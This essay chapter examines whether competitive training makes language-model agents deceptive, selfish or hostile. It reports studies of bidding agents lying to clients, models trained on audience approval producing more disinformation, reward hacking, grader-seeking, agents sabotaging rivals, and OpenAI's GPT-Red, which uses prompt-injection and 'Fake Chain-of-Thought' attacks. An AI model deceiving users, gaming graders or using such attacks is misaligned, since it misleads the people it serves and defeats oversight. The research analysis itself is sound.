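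In a simple model, a client choosing between a liar and an honest bidder checks their claims with probability q. The honest bidder wins the contract if the client checks, and the liar wins otherwise. Two bidders of the same kind each have an even chance. In a population of liars, a liar wins half its contests, while a rare honest bidder wins a fraction q of them, so deception is stable if q is below 1/2. By the same reasoning, honesty is stable if q is above 1/2.

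In the experiment, the client could never look at a bidder's profile, so q was at or near zero. Deception may well be stable under those conditions, but the conditions would be the reason. The experiment also had only one agent rewrite its prompt once, whereas a test of stability would need a population in which successful bidders multiply over many rounds, with a few honest ones added to see whether they spread.

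The researchers tried to steer the revision in a smaller experiment with ten scenarios and three models. Some agents received advice to win by deceiving, and others received advice not to lie. Agents advised not to lie could still win, and Gemini won every contest, but these winners weren't honest. Gemini and Kimi averaged more than five false claims per session after the honesty advice, compared with about 3.7 after revision without advice, though the claims were concentrated in fewer turns (about 40% of turns). Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as a sign that honesty requires more elaborate rhetoric, but they define the count as the number of distinct deceptive claims.

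The agents in this experiment also had contradictory instructions. Their basic prompt allowed them to misrepresent themselves if it helped them win, but the later advice warned that being caught would ruin their reputation, even though no agent in the arena had one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a truthful bidder would have done.

Ying and colleagues then took strategies developed in one scenario and tried them in nine new ones. Agents without adaptation won between 11% and 22% of the contests. With deception-guided strategies, Gemini and Qwen won all of them, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67%. They conclude that deception transfers between tasks better than honesty does. But the difference for Qwen was three scenarios out of nine. All nine were bidding contests with a client that couldn't check the bidders' claims, so promising whatever the client asked for would work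 equally well for a website or a catering contract. The researchers had also told the most successful agents that ethics were secondary to victory, so the result is weak evidence of what agents would become without that advice.

The agents' written reflections make it unlikely that the falsehoods were all innocent mistakes. After a revision without advice, Gemini's stated plan was to deceive in 80% of turns, and Qwen's in 60%. When asked afterwards, the agents acknowledged every deceptive statement the auditor had found, but after deception-guided revision, Gemini acknowledged only 67% and Qwen 70%. Some agents described their false claims as bluffing or as following instructions. The second description was partly correct, since the prompt had allowed deception.

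### Generations that learn to give

Keeping the winners and letting newcomers learn from them can also produce generosity. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donor game in which each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives double that amount. Agents never meet the same partner twice, so a donor can't expect its partner to repay it, but it can see how generous that partner was in the previous round and how generous the partner's earlier partner had been.

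Agents do best as a group when they all give away everything every time, which raises the average holding from 10 to 30,720 after 12 rounds. But an individual does better in the short run by accepting gifts and giving nothing. After each game, the half with the most resources survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. This continued for ten generations.

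Agents survived by doing better than other agents, which is relative selection, but whether cooperation rose or fell varied with the model. It rose in three of five runs among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell slightly in all five among GPT-4o agents. Results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were mixed, and in several runs cooperation grew and then collapsed. The opening donation in a typical Claude strategy rose from 40% of the agent's resources in the first generation to 62% in the tenth, while in a typical GPT-4o strategy it fell from 20% to 6%.

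The Claude runs that succeeded also began with more generous agents. The first generation gave an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. With so few runs, this could be chance, but it resembles the animal models in which the final outcome depends on how the ancestors behaved.

Vallinder and Hughes suggest that part of the change may have come from how each model revised the advice it inherited. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Unlike genetic mutation, which has no preferred moral direction, a language model's rewriting may push a strategy towards what the model already favours. This applies even more to the bidding experiment, where all the change came from the model's own rewriting because there was only one revision and no selection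 among competing versions.

In a second set of games, donors could punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, and their groups grew richer than they had without punishment. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and grew much poorer. All these models date from 2024, so the ranking is of little use now. But the results still show that a rule of "keep the best-scoring half" doesn't by itself determine whether agents become generous or selfish.

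Reputation probably explains much of the contrast with the bidders, since a donor could respond to how its partner had treated others. Cooperation among Claude agents rose less when the record of that treatment covered only one round. Still, cooperation between agents isn't always good for people. Vallinder and Hughes point out that agents representing different firms should not cooperate to fix prices. Opus 5 and its rivals later did so in the Arena.

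### Training on an audience's approval

Unlike these two experiments, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) changed the models' parameters. It trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Their instructions were to be truthful and to stick to the source material.

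For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different people, who each commented on both messages and voted for one. El and Zou trained the model to imitate only the winning message. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items for each job.

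The trained models won more often. After training with text feedback, Llama beat its original version in 55.9% of sales contests and 54.9% of election contests, and Qwen won 57.5% of social media contests. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content.

| Share of messages containing | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
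| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour (social media) | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Behavior got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. The paper's most quoted figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is for Qwen's social media posts, where the rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Some of the other headline figures combine results from different models. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. This doesn't exaggerate every effect, since Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2%, slightly more than the 22.3% given in the summary.

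In one exception, Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13, both very small numbers, while its sales hardly improved. In another, Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its popularity rose, so this audience's approval didn't always depend on false statements.

### Where the extra falsehoods came from

It is natural to suppose that the audience preferred false posts and that training copied its preference. A short calculation suggests that there was more to it. Let f be the share of posts containing a falsehood, and let w be the chance that such a post beats one without. If the trainer keeps the winner of each pair, the share among the kept posts is

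f + f(1 − f)(2w − 1).

This has the same form as the rule for the spread of hawks. If w is 1/2, the share stays the same. Even if the false post always wins (w = 1), the share can at most roughly double. Starting from Qwen's 1.66%, a model that imitated the kept posts exactly would reach no more than about 3.3%, but Qwen reached 4.8% with text feedback.

So training probably changed something broader than how often the model picked a false claim over a true one. El and Zou's examples suggest that it might have led the model to include more detail. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The original model's post gave no number. After one kind of training, the post gave the toll as at least 78, and after the other, as 80. Two extra deaths hardly make a post more attractive, but a precise number might. A model that includes more details also has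 more chances to get them wrong. An invented sales claim that a watch case is made of silicone looks more useful to the seller, though it too could come from a habit of adding detail.

Which of these explanations is right affects whether a post counts as deceptive. A post fits the definition used here if it gains readers because of a false claim, but not if it gains them because it is vivid and happens to contain a careless error. One way to distinguish the two cases would be to correct only the false detail and ask the audience to choose again. If the corrected version did just as well, that would suggest the false detail hadn't helped the original gain readers.

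El and Zou's study also lacks a comparison with training that involves no contest. It compares trained models with untrained ones, so the results combine the effect of the audience's choices with any effect of further training on the model's own writing. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would isolate the effect of the audience's choices. Having the audience rate each message by itself would then show whether head-to-head comparison adds anything. It may not add much, since both messages came from the same model, which had no way to sabotage a competitor.

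The effects of training depended considerably on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education and income instead of by biography, competition for approval was equally strong, and the trained models gained at least as much popularity on average. Populism and misrepresentation again increased, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%.

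The sales result carried over to real people. Shown pairs of product descriptions, they preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated figure. However, they saw only the descriptions, so they never found out whether a product described as silicone was really silicone. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can look things up and penalise fabrications, might reduce the problem. In the bidding model, such users raise q, and a seller who depends on repeat customers has more to lose each time one of them checks.

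## Whether habits learned in competition carry over to other settings

El and Zou tested their trained models only on the tasks used in training. A company that wanted to reuse the sales model as a maths tutor would need to know whether it also invents details when teaching pupils, who aren't choosing between two pitches. The company can keep the model out of sales if it misleads only customers, but if it misleads everyone, competition may have given it a drive to deceive.

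### What a direct test would need

Researchers could test whether habits learned in competition carry over to other settings by training two copies of one model on the same game for the same number of steps and varying only the reward. One copy would be rewarded for its own score (absolute reward), and the other for its own score minus its rival's (relative reward).

A repeated prisoner's dilemma would suit this purpose. In one version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, two who try to exploit each other get 1 each, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. With absolute reward, a pair does better by cooperating, and the threat of retaliation can keep both players doing so. With relative reward, meaning a player's points minus its opponent's, both players earn 0 if they make the same choice, while exploiting a cooperator earns 5.

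*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) used much the same design to study a different question. It trained three language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma under four conditions and compared them with untrained versions. The rewards combined the game's payoff with extra points for moral actions or moral reasoning. If the rewards deducted points for the rival's payoff instead of adding these extra points, the experiment would test relative reward.

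The researchers would then give both copies tasks without rivals. The tasks should not reward bad behaviour, and both copies should have the skill to do them properly.

| Trait | Task without a rival | Possible sign of a drive |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Report the results of an experiment to a user who wants the truth | More false or misleading reports than the other copy gives |
| Aggression | Share a computer with a program that is doing an unrelated job | Stopping or slowing the other program |
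| Power-seeking | Complete a job on a budget that is more than large enough | Asking for money or access that the job doesn't require |

Researchers would need to measure both copies before the competitive training, right after it, and again after a period of ordinary training as assistants. The first measurement matters because language models can have bad habits before competitive training begins, as the bidders did.

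A second pair of copies would help show which part of competition mattered. One copy would again earn absolute reward and the other relative reward, but in a game where neither player can affect the other's score. If relative reward made agents hostile only in the game where they could hurt each other, the cause would be the chance to gain by harming a rival rather than comparison alone.

Whether habits learned in competition carry over to other settings is the kind of question that Hammond and colleagues called largely unanswered in 2025. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested it in full, so for now the evidence comes from experiments that cover parts of it.

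### Skills carry over, but skill is not disposition

Skills learned in contests can carry over to other tasks. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models by self-play on simple zero-sum games to improve their reasoning. Models trained on one game also did well at unfamiliar games that required similar skills. A model trained on several games averaged 59.5% across the test games, compared with 52.9% for the best model trained on one.

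These results measure ability. At least one of the games involved betting, where bluffing can help, but a higher score in a game or on a reasoning test doesn't show whether the model has become more willing to mislead people.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) concluded that capability benchmarks can't predict differences in how often models cooperate. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 standard games. The models coordinated about equally well, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

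The same study offers a way to distinguish a strategy from a drive. When a game has a known last round, nobody can retaliate after it, so a player who cares only about its own score should defect in that round. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated in the last round 57% of the time. Google's newest models cooperated in every earlier round but always defected in the last. Cooperation was therefore a strategy for Google's models, while the Anthropic models had a tendency to cooperate that often persisted when it no longer helped their score.

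Researchers could test aggression the same way, by checking whether an agent still attacks in a last round where attacking gains it nothing. Affonso attributes the models' different characters to how their developers trained them. But those training methods differ in many ways, so comparing the models can't isolate the effect of competition.

### A deceptive trick in unfamiliar games

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring a disposition. It used reinforcement learning to train language models on games in which a minority of players hide their roles, as in Werewolf, then tested them on similar games they had not trained on.

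The rate at which hidden players copied their opponents' words to blend in rose from 2% to 45% after 120 training steps. They also did this in unfamiliar games. By 240 steps, the rate had fallen to 3%.

The trick of blending in carried over, as false promises did between the bidding scenarios that Ying and colleagues used. But blending in can help a hidden player in any game of this kind, so an agent with no drive to deceive would also do it there. The models later stopped using the trick, which suggests that they had not acquired a lasting habit, although they may have replaced it with a subtler one.

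More training also made the models more specialised. Between 180 and 240 steps, their win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% in the training games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% in the unfamiliar games. They made more invalid moves in the unfamiliar games, 8.7% compared with 5.9%. An agent that behaves oddly in a new setting may therefore be incompetent there rather than malicious.

The trained players also preferred accusations that the game record couldn't disprove over factual claims that it could. Counting only false statements would miss much of this, so a direct test should also check whether the listener ends up believing something false.

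### Forbidden cheating and permitted bluffing

Research on reward hacking provides better evidence that bad behaviour can spread. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. For example, a model that has to write a program may end the test run early so that the tests register as passed. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025) found that models that learned this narrow cheating went on to misbehave more broadly. The effect was weaker when the training prompts presented the cheating as permitted.

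Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* discusses why training a model to cheat may also lead to other bad behaviour. Language models learn from human writing that some kinds of bad behaviour go together, so if training strengthens one of them, the others may become more likely too. A model that cheats against instructions is acting like a character who might also lie or sabotage, while a model that cheats because the prompt allows it is following instructions.

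If that explanation is right, the effect of training on a model's honesty elsewhere could depend more on whether the model was allowed to deceive than on how much it deceived. Werewolf rewards bold lies, but its rules require them. El and Zou's models were told to be truthful, so any falsehoods that training rewarded also broke their instructions. The sales training might therefore harm honesty elsewhere more than Werewolf does, even though its falsehoods were rarer and milder.

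This is an inference, because the cheating models exploited a flawed scoring system and did not bluff against a rival. A model may also treat the rules of a game differently from explicit permission in a prompt. To test the idea, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same bluffing game with the same rewards, telling one that the rules allow bluffing and the other that it must be truthful. They could then compare how honest the two are in ordinary work.

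Permission is also a limited safeguard. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's models still became somewhat misaligned when the prompts permitted cheating, and cheated in later use. One possible reason is that if every prompt permits cheating, a model can get just as much reward by ignoring the permission and cheating everywhere. Games that always allow bluffing have the same weakness. A designer could mix in games that forbid and penalise bluffing, so that a model that ignored the rules would lose reward.

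None of this applies to a program like Pluribus. It learned nothing from human writing, so it has no learned association between bluffing and other misconduct, and permission to bluff would make no difference.

### Why a trait spreads in training

A trait can spread even if the reward doesn't measure it. Suppose half of a negotiating agent's replies are hostile and half are friendly. The hostile replies earn 6 points on average and the friendly ones 4, only because the hostile ones happen to contain better arguments. If training makes each reply more common in proportion to its reward, the hostile share rises from 50% to 60%.

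The Price equation describes this effect. In this simple case, a trait's frequency changes by its covariance with reward divided by the average reward, which gives 0.5/5, or 0.1. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small model with a fixed list of actions. The reward function stayed the same throughout and did not depend on the trait, but the trait spread when it accompanied good actions and declined when it accompanied bad ones.

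How common a trait is at the start also matters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that behaviour before reinforcement learning helps to predict behaviour afterwards, but that its frequency can change dramatically in between. Its predictions improved when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. In the common training method that the report analyses, each batch of attempts strengthens a behaviour by an amount proportional to

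π × A.

Here π is the share of attempts that contain the behaviour, and A is how far their average reward is above the average for all attempts, after rescaling. If their average is above that of the other attempts by g on the same scale, then A = (1 − π)g, and the push towards the behaviour is proportional to π(1 − π)g. The rule for hawks has the same form. With the same g, a model that lies in 10% of its attempts gets about nine times as strong a push towards lying as one that lies in 1%. The same contest could therefore affect two models very differently, depending on how honest they were at the start.

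*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more common. It is meant to replace verbal arguments with testable quantities. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

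An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, gives a simple model of why habits might carry over from one setting to another. An agent can approach each task with a trick that suits only that task, or by reasoning about what earns reward. Each approach improves with practice. As an invented example, suppose an agent has 1,000 practice attempts. If it trains on one task, it can use all 1,000 to practice the trick for that task. If the attempts are split evenly among 100 tasks, each trick gets at most 10, but the general approach can still improve over all 1,000 if what the agent learns in one task helps in the others. The general approach can then outperform the tricks, even if it would have done worse than the trick in training on any single task.

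In the essay's simulations, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at first. This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and that this skill transfers between tasks at least as well as the tricks do. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. One commenter suggested that motives tied to a particular context might make the best tactics there easier to find, which would work against general reward-seeking.

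### Varied contests and varied tasks

A footnote in *Physics of RL* notes that much of the same reasoning could describe power-seeking. Neither that essay nor the experiments above tested the following argument about competition. An agent trained on a single game can rely on that game's tricks, but one trained on a thousand different contests can't so easily learn a separate trick for each, and might do better with a general rule, such as "gain control of resources early" or "find out what the rival needs and block it". On this view, the broad training that makes an agent useful also makes it more likely to pick up a drive, so the risk would be low for Pluribus and much higher for Ngo's imagined executive.

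How general a rule is depends on the tasks in training. If half the tasks involve colleagues who do better when the agent helps them, blocking others no longer works across environments. Training on a mixture of contests and cooperative work might instead favour a rule such as "work out whether this is a contest". Placing coins randomly in Langosco and colleagues' game had a similar effect on a small scale.

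Training against varied opponents can make agents more cooperative. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some trained against a mixture of other learning agents and fixed strategies, which forced them to learn to recognise a partner's strategy and adapt to it during the game. These agents came to cooperate, while agents that trained only against one other learning agent ended up defecting against each other.

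An agent trained against a fixed opponent that always adapted in this way learned to extort it. In both cases the agent learned the general skill of adapting to a partner, and whether that skill led to cooperation or extortion depended on whom the agent trained with.

### A drive to please the grader

Doing whatever earns reward helps in every task, whether or not there is a rival. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training teaches this habit. It calls a model reward-seeking if the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader, the system that scores its output, rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

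A model may not treat claims in a prompt as true, so the researchers used training to instil the beliefs. They trained one copy on invented articles and papers saying that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The grader gap is the difference between how often the two copies use list comprehensions.

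For example, if the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the documents had an effect only because they mentioned list comprehensions, both copies would use them more and there would be no gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more often with the grader against users and developers. Their preferences between other authorities changed much less, so they had not simply become more obedient.

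The effect also appeared in tests of honesty. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without the tool. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, but that belief made little difference to the early version's honesty.

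To check the method, the researchers measured the grader gap of a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tasks. It averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. But the main result may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

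The o3 run was not a contest between agents, so the study doesn't show what competition does. But it suggests that competitive training could also produce an agent with a drive to do whatever wins its grader's approval, rather than a drive to deceive or attack. Such an agent would lie in a contest that seemed to reward lying and tell the truth in an honesty test. It would deceive only as a strategy, but it could do so in any setting, because almost any task might seem to have a grader.

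The direct test described above could miss this, because an agent that recognised a test of honesty would behave well in it whichever reward it had trained on. Researchers would therefore also have to vary what the agent believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

Researchers could also test this by adapting Redwood Research's proposal for making cheating models safer. The proposal is to train a model so that any wish for a high score is easy to satisfy, then tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. A model that cheated to get a high score would then have no reason to cheat, but one that cheated by reflex would continue. Similarly, researchers could tell a competitively trained agent that it had already won. If the agent believed them and kept sabotaging its rival, it would no longer be doing so to win.

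### Whether later training removes the drive

Ngo doubts whether fine-tuning would remove a motive learned in competition. Macé and colleagues describe two accounts of learning that are relevant to this doubt. The accounts differ in how much an agent's final goals depend on the order of events in training, which is called path dependence.

If path dependence is high, an agent begins with a loose collection of motives that helped it earn reward, which later settle into a fairly coherent goal. By then the agent understands training well enough to see that it can get through it by behaving well, so later training has little to correct. A motive such as "harm rivals who stand in the way" could become part of the final goal if it was present when the goal settled. Macé and colleagues expect goals to be more stable than other parts of an agent's behaviour, because agents will generally try to preserve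 them.

If path dependence is low, an agent's final behaviour depends only on what scores best under the training objective and which solutions neural networks tend to favour. Early contests would then have no effect after enough training on something else. But contests that remained part of the objective could still produce spite, even if the agent's early training had not encouraged it. Networks might also favour a solution in which the agent hides its real goal, in which case good behaviour in training would again be weak evidence of that goal.

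If path dependence is high, developers should be most careful about the early stages of training and keep agents away from contests that reward harm until their motives have settled. If it is low, the order of training would matter little, and developers should change the overall objective instead. Researchers could help decide between the two accounts by training one copy of a model on contests and then on honest assistance, and another on honest assistance alone. If the copies still differed after long training on the same honest tasks, the early contests would have had a lasting effect.

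Some evidence suggests high path dependence. The formula π(1 − π)g means that a rare behaviour spreads slowly at first, so a common one with the same advantage can take over before the rare one becomes established. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". Because of it, two models trained with the same reward can reach different solutions if they began with different habits.

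Copies of the same model can turn out differently even when they are trained the same way. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, asking it after each answer what reward it wanted to give itself. The resulting models had very different characters. Some claimed to have feelings, one sounded like a loyal party member, and another learned to praise its own answers. This is an extreme case, because a small early change in character could also change the rewards that followed. In ordinary training the model doesn't set its own reward, so runs should differ less. Still, a direct test would need several runs with competition and several without, because a chance difference between two runs could look like an effect of competition.

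There is also evidence that training can remove bad behaviour that lowers reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model called Alice answers problems, a model called Bob criticises the answers, and a third model judges. The researchers instructed Alice to give wrong final answers. At first its accuracy was much lower, but later in training it ignored the instruction and behaved just like an Alice with normal instructions.

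Bob also received a prompt that encouraged misbehaviour, and a weak judge assessed its criticisms. Bob invented arithmetic errors and bluffed often. The judge kept believing these criticisms, and training did not correct them. Both models went through the same kind of training, but only Alice's misbehaviour reduced its reward.

These were instructions in a prompt. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, and a motive built up over long training might be harder to remove. Højmark and colleagues also warn that punishing bad behaviour may only teach a model what its grader rewards, without changing its preferences. Alice's improvement doesn't rule this out, because Alice would have given right answers whether it wanted to solve problems correctly or only wanted the judge's approval.

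To settle the question, researchers would have to study the networks' internal workings as well as their behaviour. Macé and colleagues suggest designing training environments to produce a particular motive, then checking whether it appears and generalises as predicted. They add that if networks trained for a long time on mixed-motive games never developed motives that depended on whether other agents got what they wanted, those games would be unlikely to produce spite, which would count against their own worry.

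## How competitive the training of today's AI systems is

Developers mostly don't train today's AI systems competitively, as far as their public documents show. The leading language models of 2026 learn by predicting text and then by practising tasks that a grader scores. The clearest example of training against rivals is an unreleased model that OpenAI built to attack its other models.

### Prediction, practice and feedback

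Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The network has no opponent, and its score depends only on its own predictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The model's training data included public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic then trained the model to be an assistant that follows its constitution, a document describing the values the company wants Claude to have.

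OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists similar ingredients: pretraining, reinforcement learning and work on alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers intend. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reinforcement learning teaches the company's models to reason at length before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. A typical task might be to write a program that passes a set of tests, in which case the reward depends on the tests and not on how well another agent did.

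Training on feedback from judges is more like a contest. Anthropic has crowd workers choose which outputs they prefer, and when they choose between two answers, one wins and the other loses. But if both answers come from the same model, as in "Moloch's Bargain", neither can make the other worse, and the method rewards whatever appeals to the judge.

Some of the judges in training are now AI systems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model whose training other models significantly helped to supervise. A model might gain by misleading such a supervisor, but the two don't compete for the same reward.

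These accounts leave a lot out, so companies may use more competitive training than they describe. Anthropic's description of its training data and process mentions neither self-play nor rival agents, but it is only a few paragraphs long. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the previous Claude models, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed.

### Scoring attempts against each other

One common method does look competitive. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard way to train agents, and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making it popular. The score of an attempt is

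(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose four attempts earn 14, 8, 6 and 0 points. Their average is 7, and their standard deviation is 5.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus average | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | +7 | +1.4 |
| B | 8 | +1 | +0.2 |
| C | 6 | −1 | −0.2 |
| D | 0 | −7 | −1.4 |

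*COPO* (2025) explains that training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. It therefore makes B more likely and C less likely, although their rewards are close. If the other three attempts had all earned 0, training would have made C more likely.

This is relative selection, which can reward harming a rival. But developers normally run the attempts separately, so B has no way to affect A. With four attempts, an attempt's reward minus the group average equals

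3/4 × (its own reward − the average of the other three).

B can't change the average of the other three, so it can improve its score only by earning a higher reward. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) shows that, because the attempts are independent, GRPO's update reduces to an ordinary update towards higher reward, rescaled by the spread of rewards.

The incentive changes if the attempts share an environment. Suppose all four run at once on the same computer, and B deletes A's files, so A gets no reward. The rewards are now 0, 8, 6 and 0. B's relative score rises from 0.2 to about 1.3 although its own work is no better, so training makes the deletion more likely. Training also discourages the good work A did before losing its files. The group's total reward has fallen from 28 to 14, but the scoring method doesn't take the total into account.

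As in the earlier calculation, harming one rival is less useful in a larger group, but group size doesn't matter when an agent harms all its rivals at once. If an agent gives up 1 point to make every other agent lose 3, it gains 2 points on the average rival whether the group has four members or forty. An agent could do this kind of harm by filling up a shared disk.

Whether agents that work together have such an incentive depends on which scores the algorithm compares. *MetaResearcher* (2026) mentions two variants of GRPO for several agents. AT-GRPO groups scores by agent and by turn, and Dr. MAS normalises each agent's scores separately. Suppose a team includes a planner and a programmer, and the algorithm compares the programmer only with programmers in other runs. Sabotaging the planner then wouldn't improve the programmer's rank, and it would lower any reward they share. Oesterheld's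 tournament with two groups of entrants works in a similar way.

Dr. MAS reportedly makes training steadier and improves results by 5.6% in mathematical reasoning and 15.2% in search. Developers trying only to improve performance might therefore remove or create an incentive for sabotage.

GRPO can also leave existing bad habits unchanged. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every relative score is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the model learns nothing from such a group, however many of the attempts were wrong. For example, if all four attempts invent a test result and the grader gives each of them 0, the group provides no pressure towards honesty. The method also commonly penalises the model for moving too far from a fixed earlier version of itself, which could help preserve habits it already had.

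### An attacker that OpenAI keeps to itself

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a real contest between language models. GPT-Red specialises in finding weaknesses, including through prompt injection (hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read). OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning alongside a varied set of defenders. GPT-Red earned reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned reward for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks, a process called an autocurriculum. OpenAI used as much computing power for this as for some of its largest training runs after pretraining.

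In scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

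While training to defeat other models, an early version discovered what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks. These contain text that imitates the target's private reasoning, so the target may treat the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. Such attacks are deception in the sense used here. Their success rate against GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more.

However, OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for fooling other models, whereas the agents in Gathering earned points only for apples and learned to attack as a means to that end. GPT-Red is therefore good evidence that competition can build skill at deception, but poor evidence that it creates an unintended motive. OpenAI also asked GPT-Red to attack in its tests on new targets, and the announcement reports no test of whether it still tries to manipulate people during ordinary work.

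OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that malicious users can't exploit GPT-Red's skills. The released models learn only to defend themselves. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training, and had used earlier attackers in the same way for each main model since GPT-5.3. A defender has to ignore the hidden instructions and finish the user's task, and it can't gain by harming the attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol now fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks.

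GPT-6 Astra continued this training. It resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, it also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. Practice against attackers may have contributed little to this, since OpenAI also changed the pretraining data and the way it graded reinforcement learning. OpenAI warns that a model may recognise when someone is testing it. Still, there is no sign in these figures that learning to resist attacks made the model more hostile in other work.

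Developers don't have to keep the attacking and defending models separate. Some researchers have trained a single model to alternate between the two roles. If a company released such a model, users would get the same model that had learned to deceive.

### Competition for users

AI companies compete for customers even when their models never train against each other. This competition affects the models more slowly and less directly than a contest in training does. Losing a customer doesn't itself change a chatbot's parameters, and it affects the next version only if people at the company find out why the customer left and make changes.

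The traits that help a system compete are also different. A chatbot usually doesn't meet its rivals, so it has few chances to attack them, but it can make people want to come back. Suppose one assistant keeps 84% of its users each month and another keeps 80%. After a year, the first still has about 12% of its original users and the second about 7%. Competition rewards good work if the first assistant keeps more users by giving better answers, but it rewards flattery or fostering dependence if those are the reason people stay.

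OpenAI evidently considers dependence a real possibility, since it says in its system card that its models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. A rule like this can counter market pressure if the company enforces it. It is also an example of the control over AI's traits that Boudry and Friederich compare to domestication.

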